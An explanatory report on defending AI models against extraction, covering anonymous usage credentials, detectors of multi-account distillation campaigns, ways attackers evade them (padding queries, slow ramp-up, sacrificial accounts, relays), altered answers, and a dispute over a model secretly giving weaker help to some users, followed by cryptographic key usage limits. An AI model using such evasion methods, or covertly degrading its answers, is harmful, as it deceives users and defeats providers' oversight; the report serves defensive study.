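Showing one token takes 35 *exponentiations*, the slow step in this kind of cryptography. If the limit is one use per period, it takes 13. An earlier scheme that allowed only one use per period needed 57 + 68k exponentiations to reduce the chance of successful cheating to 1 in 2ᵏ. Reducing that chance to about one in a million (k = 20) took 1,417 exponentiations.

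An honest user's program might crash, lose its record of having used a token, and send the token again. Because the server picks a new R each time, the repeat would reveal the user's identity. Camenisch and colleagues therefore designed an optional version that allows a fixed number of accidental repeats before it reveals anyone.

### Recent designs for web services

In February 2026, engineers at Apple and Cloudflare published a revised draft of a similar protocol for websites, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026). The client hides its counter in each request and proves that the counter is below the limit. It also sends a tag that depends on the counter and on a public *context*, which could be the name of the service and today's date. If a client uses the same counter value twice in one context, the two tags match, and the server can refuse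 the second request. The match reveals that both requests came from the same client, but not who the client is. Only a server that holds the issuer's private key can check these credentials.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes using anonymous credentials to limit AI agents without tracking the people they work for. But the IETF, which develops internet standards, has since listed the standards draft as expired and marked it a "Dead WG Document".

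Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed a version for paid AI services in 2026. The user puts a deposit D into a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. Each request reserves the most it could cost, Cₘₐₓ, and the server later refunds the part it did not need. The user proves that ticket number i, counting from zero, satisfies

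(i + 1) × Cₘₐₓ ≤ D + R

where R is now the total of all refunds so far. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum cost of 20 cents, the user can make 500 requests before receiving any refunds. If every request really costs 5 cents and the refunds arrive promptly, the user can make 1,997.

To stop anyone from spending a ticket twice, each request also reveals one point on a straight line:

y = k + a × x

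Each message gives the server one point (x, y) on the line y = k + ax, where k is the user's secret key, a is a number derived from k and the ticket number, and x is a hash of the message. One point reveals nothing useful about k. But if the user uses the same ticket for two different messages, the server gets two points on the same line and can solve for k. For example, the points (2, 17) and (3, 22) give a slope of 5, so k is 17 − 2 × 5 = 7. Anyone who knows k can claim the user's deposit. Resending an identical message gives the same point again, so an ordinary retry doesn't expose k.

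The design includes a second deposit that users can lose if they break the provider's rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon. The provider can destroy this money but cannot keep it, so it has no financial reason to accuse users falsely.

Several people who replied to the proposal doubted that it would keep users anonymous. A former engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, pointed out that the server still sees each answer's length and how quickly the model produces it, and could use these to link one person's requests. Others said the prompts themselves would eventually identify their author. Another reply in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion noted that the deposit is a public transaction, which an observer may be able to trace to a named customer of a cryptocurrency exchange.

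### Why anonymous limits still need one credential per person

These schemes all enforce a limit on a credential, and someone who holds K credentials gets K times the limit:

| Scheme | What the limit applies to | How someone gets another allowance | What the server learns from a reused number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camenisch and colleagues | One credential in one time period | Obtain another credential from the issuer | The user's public key |
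| Yun and colleagues | One credential in one context | Obtain another credential from the server | That the same client made both requests |
| Crapis and Buterin | One deposit plus its refunds | Make another deposit | The user's secret key |

An issuer who wants to limit each person's use therefore has to ensure that nobody gets a second credential, which takes the same identity checks as before. Users still gain substantial privacy, because the issuer learns who holds a credential but not what they ask. Crapis and Buterin's proposal includes no such checks. It guarantees that users pay for what they use, but a company that wants to copy a model can pay for as many deposits as it needs.

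Even a perfect issuer cannot stop people from lending their credentials. A transfer station could pay 10,000 people to submit its requests with their credentials and collect 10,000 allowances without forging anything.

Anonymity would also make such a pool harder to find. Anthropic connected the 24,000 accounts through payment details, timing and metadata. Several of the measures described earlier estimate how much of a model one customer has explored, which requires linking that customer's queries, and these credentials hide that link. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft that builds on the Apple and Cloudflare protocol, acknowledges that it cannot support lists of banned clients or audits of a client's behaviour. Anonymous credentials are therefore better suited to sharing out capacity, or to services where each answer reveals little, than to protecting a model that competitors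 want to copy.

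## Detecting extraction spread over many accounts and responding to it

An attacker can use different payment details and metadata for each account, but every account still has to send queries. A provider that has no other way to link the accounts can look for signs of extraction in those queries. The earliest detectors examined each account's queries separately.

### Detectors that examine one account

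Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA (2019) to protect image classifiers. For each new picture an account sends, PRADA finds the most similar earlier picture that the model put in the same class and records the distance between the two. Ordinary customers' distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers often make artificial pictures by slightly altering old ones, so their distances follow a different pattern. PRADA flags an account when its distances fail a standard statistical test for fitting a bell curve.

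Suppose an attacker makes ten versions of every picture. If one account sends them all, nine in ten closely match a picture it sent earlier. If ten accounts each send one version of every picture, no account sends a close match to its own earlier pictures, so PRADA measures nothing unusual.

A later detector, SEAT, looks for pairs of similar queries from the same account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that attackers who adapt to SEAT need 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. This seriously hinders them only if accounts are expensive.

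These detectors can also miss an attack that comes from a single account. Liu and colleagues tested three of them on batches of 50 queries. The third, MMD, measures how far a batch as a whole differs from ordinary traffic:

MMD² = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within ordinary traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

The result is close to zero if the batch's queries resemble ordinary ones as much as they resemble each other. The team set each detector's threshold on 16 batches of ordinary queries, then tried it on 20 batches from each attack and four more ordinary batches:

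| Detector | SeqKD batches caught (fixed pool of questions) | QEDKS batches caught (generated questions) | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

QEDKS used templates and follow-ups to expand three starting questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-up questions, so its queries were unusually alike. SeqKD's questions came mostly from real chatbot conversations, and the detectors almost never caught them. The false alarm figures are very uncertain, because a detector that flagged half of all batches of ordinary traffic would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of four.

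### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar studied whether a provider could instead find a group of accounts whose queries are unusual together. The study used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar designed the detectors on about one million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then fixed every setting and tested the detectors once on data from 17 later weeks.

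Into each week's real traffic, Khilar inserted a simulated campaign of 50 accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, to match the volume of ordinary accounts. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries on similar subjects get similar lists.
2. It combines each account's lists for the week and subtracts what the previous four weeks of traffic would predict. The result is an arrow *y* that shows which subjects the account asks about more than usual.
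3. It finds a group of accounts whose arrows point in similar directions.
4. It scores how closely the group concentrates on a subject, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of those from past weeks.

Khilar's first version of step 3 compared accounts a and b by multiplying their arrows, y_a · y_b. The product depends on how long the arrows are, so attackers can lower it by mixing in ordinary queries. Suppose two colluding accounts have arrows of length 4 in the same direction, for a product of 16. If each replaces half its queries with ordinary ones, the arrows shrink to about 2 and the product falls to about 4. An innocent student who asks only about chemistry might have an arrow of length 5, whose product with itself is 25, and would then stand out more than the colluding accounts.

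The improved version, which Khilar calls *hollowed selection*, uses only the directions:

R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| × |y_b|) for two different accounts, and R_aa = 0

In the example, R is 1 for the colluding pair both before and after padding, and the student's comparison with themselves no longer counts. Real arrows also contain random variation, so padding still makes a campaign somewhat harder to find.

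A third version scores up to 20 groups a week instead of one. These are the results for the 17 later weeks:

| | First version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless samples flagged | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign using a dataset of maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, half padded with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
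| Random prompts from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless customer testing a model on school maths from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |

The monitors caught plain campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, while detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% in the earlier data. When Khilar repeated the test with different random draws, hollowed selection caught padded campaigns in 50 to 57% of weeks. It caught 89% with a different method of converting queries into numbers, and 96% when the monitor examined all of each week's accounts.

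The false alarm rates were nearly twice the intended 1%. They are also uncertain, because they are based on only 17 weeks, and all the false alarms occurred in two or three of those weeks.

This study treated each scrambled IP address as an account, so an office or family that shares an address counts as one account, and a person who moves between home and work may count as two. WildChat also contains consumer conversations rather than API traffic. Companies' programs often send the same kind of prompt thousands of times, so an API provider would probably see more innocent groups that look like campaigns.

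### Why the method fails in a large population

The 50 colluders made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each sample. A commercial provider might have 100,000 active accounts, and 50 colluders would be only 0.05% of them. When the colluders' share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that could reliably catch campaigns while keeping false alarms near 1%.

Even in populations of 10,000 accounts, the campaign's 50 accounts, scored as a group, exceeded the alarm threshold every time, but the first version no longer selected the right accounts. Examining up to 20 groups found 93 to 100% of unpadded campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only when Khilar set the threshold using the same harmless samples it was being tested on, which a provider could not do. With a threshold set in advance, the lowest false alarm rate was 5%.

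The method works much better alongside other evidence. If payment details or metadata had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, adding the accounts most similar to them recovered 96 to 100% of the whole campaign. Khilar assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for, so a real investigation would be harder.

### Why ordinary users set the limit

Ordinary users also act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a deadline, and a company may run one script from several accounts. To keep false alarms rare, the provider must set its threshold above nearly all these groups, so it can catch only a campaign that stands out more than they do. Khilar calls this the *benign-coordination barrier*.

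The limit is easiest to see if an innocent group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign. Let π be the chance that such a group appears in a given week, and α the highest false alarm rate the provider will accept. Any test based on queries treats the two groups the same way, so

chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

If a group of legitimate users that looks like the campaign appears in 20% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. The provider can raise that limit only by accepting more false alarms or finding other evidence that distinguishes the two groups.

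The customer in the table who tested a model from ten accounts is a lookalike. The monitor detects groups of accounts asking about an unusual subject, whatever their reason. The amount of innocent coordination also changes over time. By one of Khilar's measures, it was 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the earlier data and 2.22 times in the later weeks. A provider therefore has to keep measuring its own traffic.

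An imperfect imitation of ordinary users delays detection instead of preventing it. If D measures how much evidence against the campaign an average week provides, the best possible test needs about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks. With α at 1%, that is 4.6 weeks when D is 1 and 9.2 weeks when D is 0.5.

Khilar used the same reasoning to estimate how many useful questions an attacker can hide among real users' prompts. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries are already about the subject the attacker wants. Over n queries, the attacker can add only about

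√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

more before an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch would notice. In WildChat, 1.48% of queries were about the relevant kind of maths. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks could therefore add about 51 to the 291 that the same number of ordinary queries would contain. Sending four times as many queries would only double the 51. A real monitor does not know which accounts to watch, so a real attacker would have more room.

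### A computational limit

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied *observational* defences, which look only at a client's queries. Such a defence is *complete* if ordinary clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it stops attackers from copying the model. Karchmer proved that no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound if a moderately sized decision tree could represent the model.

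The proof uses an attack whose queries look ordinary to any efficient test but contain a hidden pattern. The attacker knows the pattern and uses it to extract information from the answers. The proof assumes that a cryptography problem called *learning parity with noise* is very hard to solve. The problem is to recover a secret string of bits from many simple equations about it, some of which are wrong.

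Khilar's bound applies when the campaign's queries have exactly the same statistical pattern as an innocent group's. Karchmer's applies even when the patterns differ, as long as no reasonably fast program can tell them apart. But a large language model is much more complicated than a moderate decision tree, and an attacker would have to hide the pattern in sensible prompts. Karchmer's theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for observational defences, but it doesn't provide a practical attack on a chatbot.

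### What it costs an attacker to stay hidden

An attacker who avoids detection may have to ask less useful questions. To measure the cost, Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the data each campaign would have collected. The model could solve only 3.5% of a set of school maths problems before training. These are its gains after 3,000 queries:

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Result against the detectors |
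|---|---|---|
| Dataset of maths problems | 10.4 | Caught in most weeks |
| The same, half padded | 7.6 | Only hollowed selection caught it in the later weeks |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | Evaded all |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 2.2 | Evaded all |

Campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the gain from the plain campaign (4.4 points out of 10.4). The attacker struggled to find questions that were both useful and ordinary-looking. Khilar had another small model rewrite 5,000 maths problems in the style of WildChat users, and a classifier rated only 7.9% of them as realistic. A leading model would probably write much better imitations.

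The 42% figure comes from one student model and one test of 400 problems, on which hidden campaigns produced only 4 to 18 extra correct answers. It also applies only when the student lacks the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already do some maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions, and padding half the campaign with ordinary prompts did not reduce that gain. AI companies that copy a leading model usually start with a capable model of their own, so hiding may reduce their gains much less than it did for Khilar's simulated attacker.

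Even quick detection may come too late. A plain campaign triggered an alarm in its first week, but by then its 1,640 queries had improved the student model by 8.8 points, more than half of what it gained from 10,000 queries. A provider that acts on the first weekly alarm must also expect false alarms. Over 16 weeks without a campaign, a quarter of the test runs produced at least one. A stricter rule, which kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took three weeks to catch the plain campaign.

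### Attacks on the monitor

Attackers can also get the monitor to treat a campaign as normal by starting small and growing slowly, because its baseline comes from past weeks. When Khilar increased a campaign gradually over eight weeks, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the version that examined up to 20 groups fell from 89% to zero. A long history does not solve this, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores and a campaign can raise it by contaminating slightly more than 1% of them. Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed baseline alongside the current one.

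An attacker can also sacrifice a few accounts by having them send the campaign's most distinctive queries. In one test, five accounts did this, and the first version of the monitor flagged them but missed the other 45. Hollowed selection still flagged about half of those 45, because concentrating the unusual queries in a few accounts did not change the direction that all 50 accounts shared.

Some of the campaigns that providers have disclosed were easier to detect than others. Anthropic said the prompts in the campaigns it reported in February differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. In September, it reported a larger campaign that made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts. According to Khilar, each account averaged several hundred exchanges a day and all of them used the same fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to link them.

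Another operation forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. Such a relay has an unlimited supply of realistic questions because real people write them. If its accounts behave like ordinary ones, no monitor can find them from the queries alone. Relays may still be detectable because they mix many people's conversations in one account, but Khilar did not simulate relays.

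### What to do with a flagged account

A provider that suspects an account of copying has four main options:

| Response | Effect on a copier | How the copier finds out | Effect on a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the account | Has to replace it | Immediately | Loses the service |
| Slow it down | Takes longer or moves work elsewhere | From the delays | Waits longer |
| Use a weaker model | Gets less valuable answers | From a notice, or by comparing answers | Gets worse answers |
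| Alter the answers | Pays for less useful training data | By checking their quality | May rely on worse answers without knowing it |

Blocking accounts is simple, but the attacker learns from it which behaviour to avoid. If the attacker can easily replace blocked accounts, the provider may learn more by watching the network for a while, although the copying continues in the meantime.

Slowing accounts can help a provider test its suspicion that they are working with others. Khilar proposes choosing at random which weeks to slow a suspicious group and checking whether other accounts pick up the work. With 12 weeks, there are 4,094 possible schedules that include both slowed and normal weeks. If the other accounts' activity matches the real schedule better than 99% of the alternatives, coincidence is unlikely. Because the provider picks the weeks at random, an attacker cannot distort the test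 by gradually changing the accounts' baseline activity.

In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the slowed group, while campaigns that did not move their work lost 40% of their output. But the test also flagged 82 to 98% of innocent teams whose software automatically switched accounts when one slowed down. It takes about three months, so it is better for confirming a long campaign than for stopping a new one.

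### Do altered answers spoil a copy?

In their advisory on Chinese distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the copiers gain less from their campaigns. Liu and colleagues tested three methods of doing this. ADS changes how the model chooses words so that its answers are worse training data. DOGe retrains part of the model for the same purpose. Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before sending it to the customer.

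The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 of its answers. The table shows the students' average accuracy on six tests:

| Attack | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the nine altered sets produced slightly better student models. Trace Rewriting lowered accuracy in all three attacks, by at most 0.8 points. A provider that used these methods on everyone would risk giving honest customers worse answers for very little protection.

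Providers can also put a hidden statistical mark in their answers and look for it later in a suspected copy. Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of mark and found that they did not reliably survive training. One test, called Radioactivity, gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for a QEDKS student trained on marked answers and almost the same value for a student trained on unmarked answers. A p-value that low would normally look like overwhelming evidence of copying, so a provider that relied on this test alone could wrongly accuse a rival of training on its marked answers.

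An attacker with several accounts can check for altered answers by sending the same question from a flagged account and a new one, then comparing the replies. An honest customer with one account can't make this comparison and has less reason to be suspicious. The agencies say the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

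A dispute in June 2026 showed how customers react to changes they cannot see. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made the model give less effective help, without telling the user, on requests about developing leading language models, such as work on large training systems. Anthropic disclosed this in the *system card*, a long technical document about the model, but not in the launch announcement. Requests that looked like distillation, however, went visibly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

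AI researchers objected strongly, partly because they could not know whether the safeguard had affected their own work. A user who gets a refusal can complain or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets worse code may spend days looking for the fault, or never find it. Hidden safeguards also deprive the provider of complaints that would help it correct false alarms.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and have very few false alarms, which let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API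 customers a reason.

The agencies published their advice to alter answers three months later. It is narrower than Anthropic's hidden safeguard because it covers suspected copiers, while the safeguard covered anyone who asked for a certain kind of help. But an innocent customer whom a detector mistakes for a copier would face the same problem. Detectors flag companies that test models as readily as those that copy them, so secretly altered answers could also make a customer's test results wrong.

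Less drastic hidden adjustments are already in use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier flags a request as a possible attempt to get spam or malware. A customer wrongly flagged for writing legitimate marketing emails might get a more cautious reply, which is less harmful than a deliberately flawed one.

### Anthropic's defences in October 2026

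By October, Anthropic was relying mainly on measures that kept copiers from obtaining Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

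Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people trying to copy the model value this text because it shows how the model reaches its conclusions. The API gives customers the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which their programs can send back as a conversation continues. If an attacker could move a block to other accounts, each account could try a different way to make Claude reveal its contents.

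On several recent models, Anthropic therefore lets only the account that created a block, or a linked account, reuse it. It also stops older models from reading newer models' reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that API accounts created since 31 August cannot alter certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it found the most distillation there, and extended the rule to all API accounts for Fable 5.2.

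Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to extract reasoning, and says the classifier is about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company also caps the usage of persistent abusers and has given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

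The 90 to 99% fall is large, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some attackers switched to methods its systems did not detect, the measured total would fall even if the real total did not. An audit could test this by having outside teams run secret extraction campaigns and checking how many Anthropic counted. The measurement also covers only Anthropic's own platform, as KultureGeek notes, so copying through other companies' services could have increased.

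The fall in reasoning tokens also does not measure how much worse the resulting copies are. Attackers can still train on Claude's final answers, and a capable student model may need only a small amount of data. The campaign Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February involved over 13 million exchanges. If the new measures had reduced that number by 90 to 99%, between 130,000 and 1.3 million would have remained. Even the lower figure is more than twice the 59,000 queries used to build the s1 reasoning model.

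### What a 0.1% false alarm rate means

Anthropic reports a false alarm rate below 0.1% for its classifier. If that applies to individual requests, the classifier wrongly flags up to

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

of every million innocent requests. An agent that made 50 calls to complete a task would have up to a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. In practice they would probably fall repeatedly on customers whose ordinary work resembles extraction, such as people who study how models reason.

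The share of flagged requests that really come from copiers depends on how common copying is. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests:

| Extraction attempts per million requests | Attempts caught | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

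A provider should therefore be slow to ban an account over a single flag when copying is rare. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence, unless the account's innocent requests would all trigger the classifier for the same reason.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, in cases where it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. This makes it more expensive for attackers to keep trying new wordings until one works. If each blocked request cost two cents, an attacker would pay $20,000 for a million failed attempts, while innocent customers would together pay at most $20 for wrongly blocked requests out of every million they sent. However, a customer whose normal work keeps triggering the filter would pay repeatedly without getting an answer.

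## Limiting how often a cryptographic key is used

Owners cap the use of cryptographic keys for two reasons. Some keys become less secure each time they encrypt or sign something, so their owners must eventually replace them. And an intruder who can use a key but not copy it can do less damage if the key will work only a few more times.

### Why random nonces wear out a key

AES, the standard cipher for most data, scrambles 16 bytes at a time. *AES-GCM* uses AES to encrypt longer messages and detect tampering. Preuß Mattsson's *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* describes it as the most widely used method of its kind. For each message, the computer combines the key with a *nonce*, a 96-bit number that should never repeat, to produce a random-looking pad as long as the message. It then adds the pad to the message bit by bit, without carrying, an operation written ⊕.

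Two messages M₁ and M₂ that share a key and a nonce also share a pad P. An attacker who adds the two encrypted messages together can remove it:

(M₁ ⊕ P) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ P) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

If GCM encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, anyone who knows one of the messages can read the other. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) notes that a repeated nonce can also expose the subkey that GCM uses to detect tampering. An attacker with that subkey can alter other messages without the recipient noticing.

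An owner could number the messages 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Gueron, who has proposed a variant of GCM that can safely encrypt more messages, points out that such a counter can be burdensome to maintain and easy to get wrong. Many systems therefore choose each nonce at random and accept a small chance of a repeat.

That chance is easy to estimate. Among n messages there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of sharing a nonce. The chance of at least one repeat is therefore about

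n²/2 × 1/2⁹⁶ = n²/2⁹⁷

NIST limits a key used with random nonces to 2³² encryptions, or about 4.3 billion. At that point the chance of a repeated nonce is 2⁶⁴/2⁹⁷ = 2⁻³³, or about 1 in 8.6 billion. Encrypting ten times as many messages would make a repeat a hundred times as likely.

A service that encrypts a million messages a second reaches the limit in 72 minutes, which participants at two NIST workshops called a significant problem. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with 192-bit nonces and a limit of 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key, which would keep the chance of a repeated nonce at about 2⁻⁶⁵. In June 2026, NIST was still asking for comments before writing a draft.

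### Encrypting a weight file

GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so the owner of a 2-terabyte weight file has to split it into chunks. Smaller chunks are more convenient to load and check, but each one uses up an encryption:

| Chunk size | Encryptions per copy of the file | Chance of a repeated nonce in one copy | Copies one key can encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 2,000 | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 2.1 million |
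| 1 megabyte | 2 million | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2,147 |
| 4 kilobytes | 500 million | 1 in 6 × 10¹¹ | 8 |

A finished model is safe with any of these chunk sizes because the owner encrypts it only once. But if a company saves an encrypted copy every hour during training, using the same key and 4-kilobyte chunks, the key would reach NIST's limit within a working day. The company can avoid this by using a new key for each copy.

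Decrypting the file doesn't count towards the limit because it doesn't make a repeated nonce any more likely, even if a thousand servers decrypt the same copy every day for years.

### Limits on the amount of data

AES-GCM keys also wear out when nonces never repeat. Under one key, AES never turns two different input blocks into the same output block, while truly random blocks would occasionally match. After enough data, an attacker can notice that the matches are missing and tell the pad from a random one. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, put the attacker's chance of success at no more than

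(s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

Here s is the number of 16-byte blocks and q is the number of messages. This is nearly the same formula as before, with 128-bit blocks in place of 96-bit nonces.

TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, aims to keep this chance below 2⁻⁶⁰. It sends data in *records* of up to 2¹⁰ blocks, or 16 kilobytes. With full records, the formula allows

q ≤ 2^34.5 / (2¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 24 million

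records, which hold about 389 gigabytes. A connection running at 1 gigabit per second would reach the limit in 52 minutes and then have to switch to a new key.

By the same standard, one key could not encrypt a whole 2-terabyte weight file, because an attacker's chance of distinguishing the encrypted file from random data would be about 26 times TLS's target. That chance is still only 1 in 44 quadrillion, and distinguishing the file from random data is far short of reading the weights. Günther and colleagues leave each application to choose its own target, and an owner could reasonably accept a higher one here. An owner who prefers to split the file among several keys should use the draft's separate limits for multiple keys.

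The limit also depends on the cipher. ChaCha20-Poly1305, a common alternative to AES-GCM, has no comparable limit on how much it can encrypt. With both ciphers, an owner also has to count failed decryptions, because each may be an attempted forgery. But TLS's target for forgeries allows around 2⁶⁰ failures with AES-GCM, so in practice the owner decides when to change an AES-GCM key by counting encryptions.

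### Signing keys that run out

Some signing keys have a much stricter limit and can safely sign only one message. These keys are the basic building block of *hash-based signatures*, which are attractive because they should remain secure against quantum computers. The signatures rely on hash functions, which turn any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse.

In the simplest scheme, the signer creates two secret numbers for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign, the signer reveals the secret that matches each bit. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published hashes.

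With three-bit messages, signing 010 reveals three of the key's six secrets. If the signer then uses the same key to sign 101, that reveals the other three, and anyone who has seen both signatures can sign any three-bit message.

Signers normally sign a 256-bit hash of the message, so forgery takes a few more uses. Each extra signature halves the number of positions where the forger still lacks one of the two secrets, so about 16 are left after five signatures. The forger can then find a message whose hash fits by trying about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, slightly different versions. The standard schemes use a more compact design, but reusing a key lets people forge those signatures too.

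A publisher needs more than one signature, so schemes such as XMSS and LMS combine many one-time keys in a tree. The signer makes 2ʰ one-time keys, hashes their public halves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains after h rounds. This last hash, the *root*, is the public key. Each signature includes h hashes from the tree, which let the recipient check that the one-time key belongs to the tree.

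A tree of height h gives 2ʰ signatures. A height of 10 gives 1,024, enough for a publisher that signs one update a month for 85 years. A height of 20 gives 1,048,576. Each extra level doubles the number of signatures and the work of creating the key, but adds only one hash to each signature.

These schemes are called *stateful* because the signer must track which one-time keys it has used. If an administrator restores the signing server from last week's backup, the server will reuse the keys it has used since. A crash can also cause reuse if the server releases a signature before recording it. The server should update its record first, so that a crash at worst wastes one key. Stateful schemes are among NIST's approved signature methods, according to the Federal Register (2024).

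### Signing without a record

*SLH-DSA*, a newer standard, removes the need for a record. Each signature uses a key chosen effectively at random from the bottom of a very large tree, and each of those keys can safely be reused a few times. IETF's *SLH-DSA Signature Algorithm in CMS* (2024) describes it as much less fragile than stateful schemes. Too many signatures would still cause too much reuse, so the designers set a limit of 2⁶⁴ signatures, which would take 585 years to reach at a billion signatures a second.

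A limit as high as 2⁶⁴ signatures makes each signature large and slow to produce. The smallest in the current standard is 7,856 bytes and takes about 0.2 seconds to produce on the processor in NIST's presentation. Fluhrer and Dang (2024) point out in *Smaller Sphincs+* that many signers will never need close to that many signatures, and that a lower limit allows shorter ones.

NIST has followed this up with a draft standard, *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026), which specifies six versions that can sign at most 2²⁴ times per key, or about 16.8 million. They are meant for software, firmware and digital certificates, and NIST does not approve them for general use. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the standard as a draft in August 2026.

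A publisher that signs only finished releases would never come close to 16.8 million signatures, but a build server that automatically signed one test version every second would reach that number in 194 days. The algorithm keeps no record of past signatures and will not stop at the limit, so Moody and Dang tell users to make sure in advance that a key can never exceed it. NIST decided against even lower limits for now, partly because misuse poses a greater security risk when the limit is lower.

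### How a key manager keeps count

Large organisations often store their keys on a central server called a key manager. Programs can communicate with it through KMIP, a standard from the industry group OASIS. OASIS's *Key Management Interoperability Protocol Specification Version 2.1* defines a *Usage Limits* attribute with three parts:

- The total is the number of units that the key may protect over its whole life.
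- The count is the number of units remaining.
- The unit is the thing counted, such as bytes or objects.

Commercial key managers support the usage-limits attribute, and Oracle's *OKVUsageLimits* documentation describes a function for reading each part of it. An owner could limit a signing key to 15 objects, or an AES-GCM key to 389 gigabytes. The owner can change the total only before the key is first used, and programs can never edit the count.

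A program can send data to the key manager, which encrypts or signs it and reduces the key's remaining usage count. Or the program can fetch a copy of the key and request an allowance. OASIS's *Comments on GetUsageAllocation* describes this request, in which the program states how many units it wants to protect. The key manager subtracts them from the count but cannot monitor what the program then does with its copy. The cap therefore limits an intruder only if the key never leaves the key manager, which the owner can ensure by marking the key as non-extractable.

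KMIP's usage limits apply only to encrypting, signing and similar operations. Under the standard, use for decryption and verification "is not limited". This is sensible for keys that weaken as they encrypt more data, since decrypting does not weaken them and a ban would lock owners out of their own data. In a working draft of version 3.0, OASIS (2024) added that a key becomes inactive when it reaches its usage limit. But the owner can still use an inactive key to decrypt old data in exceptional circumstances. KMIP's limit therefore does not protect against an intruder who wants to decrypt data.

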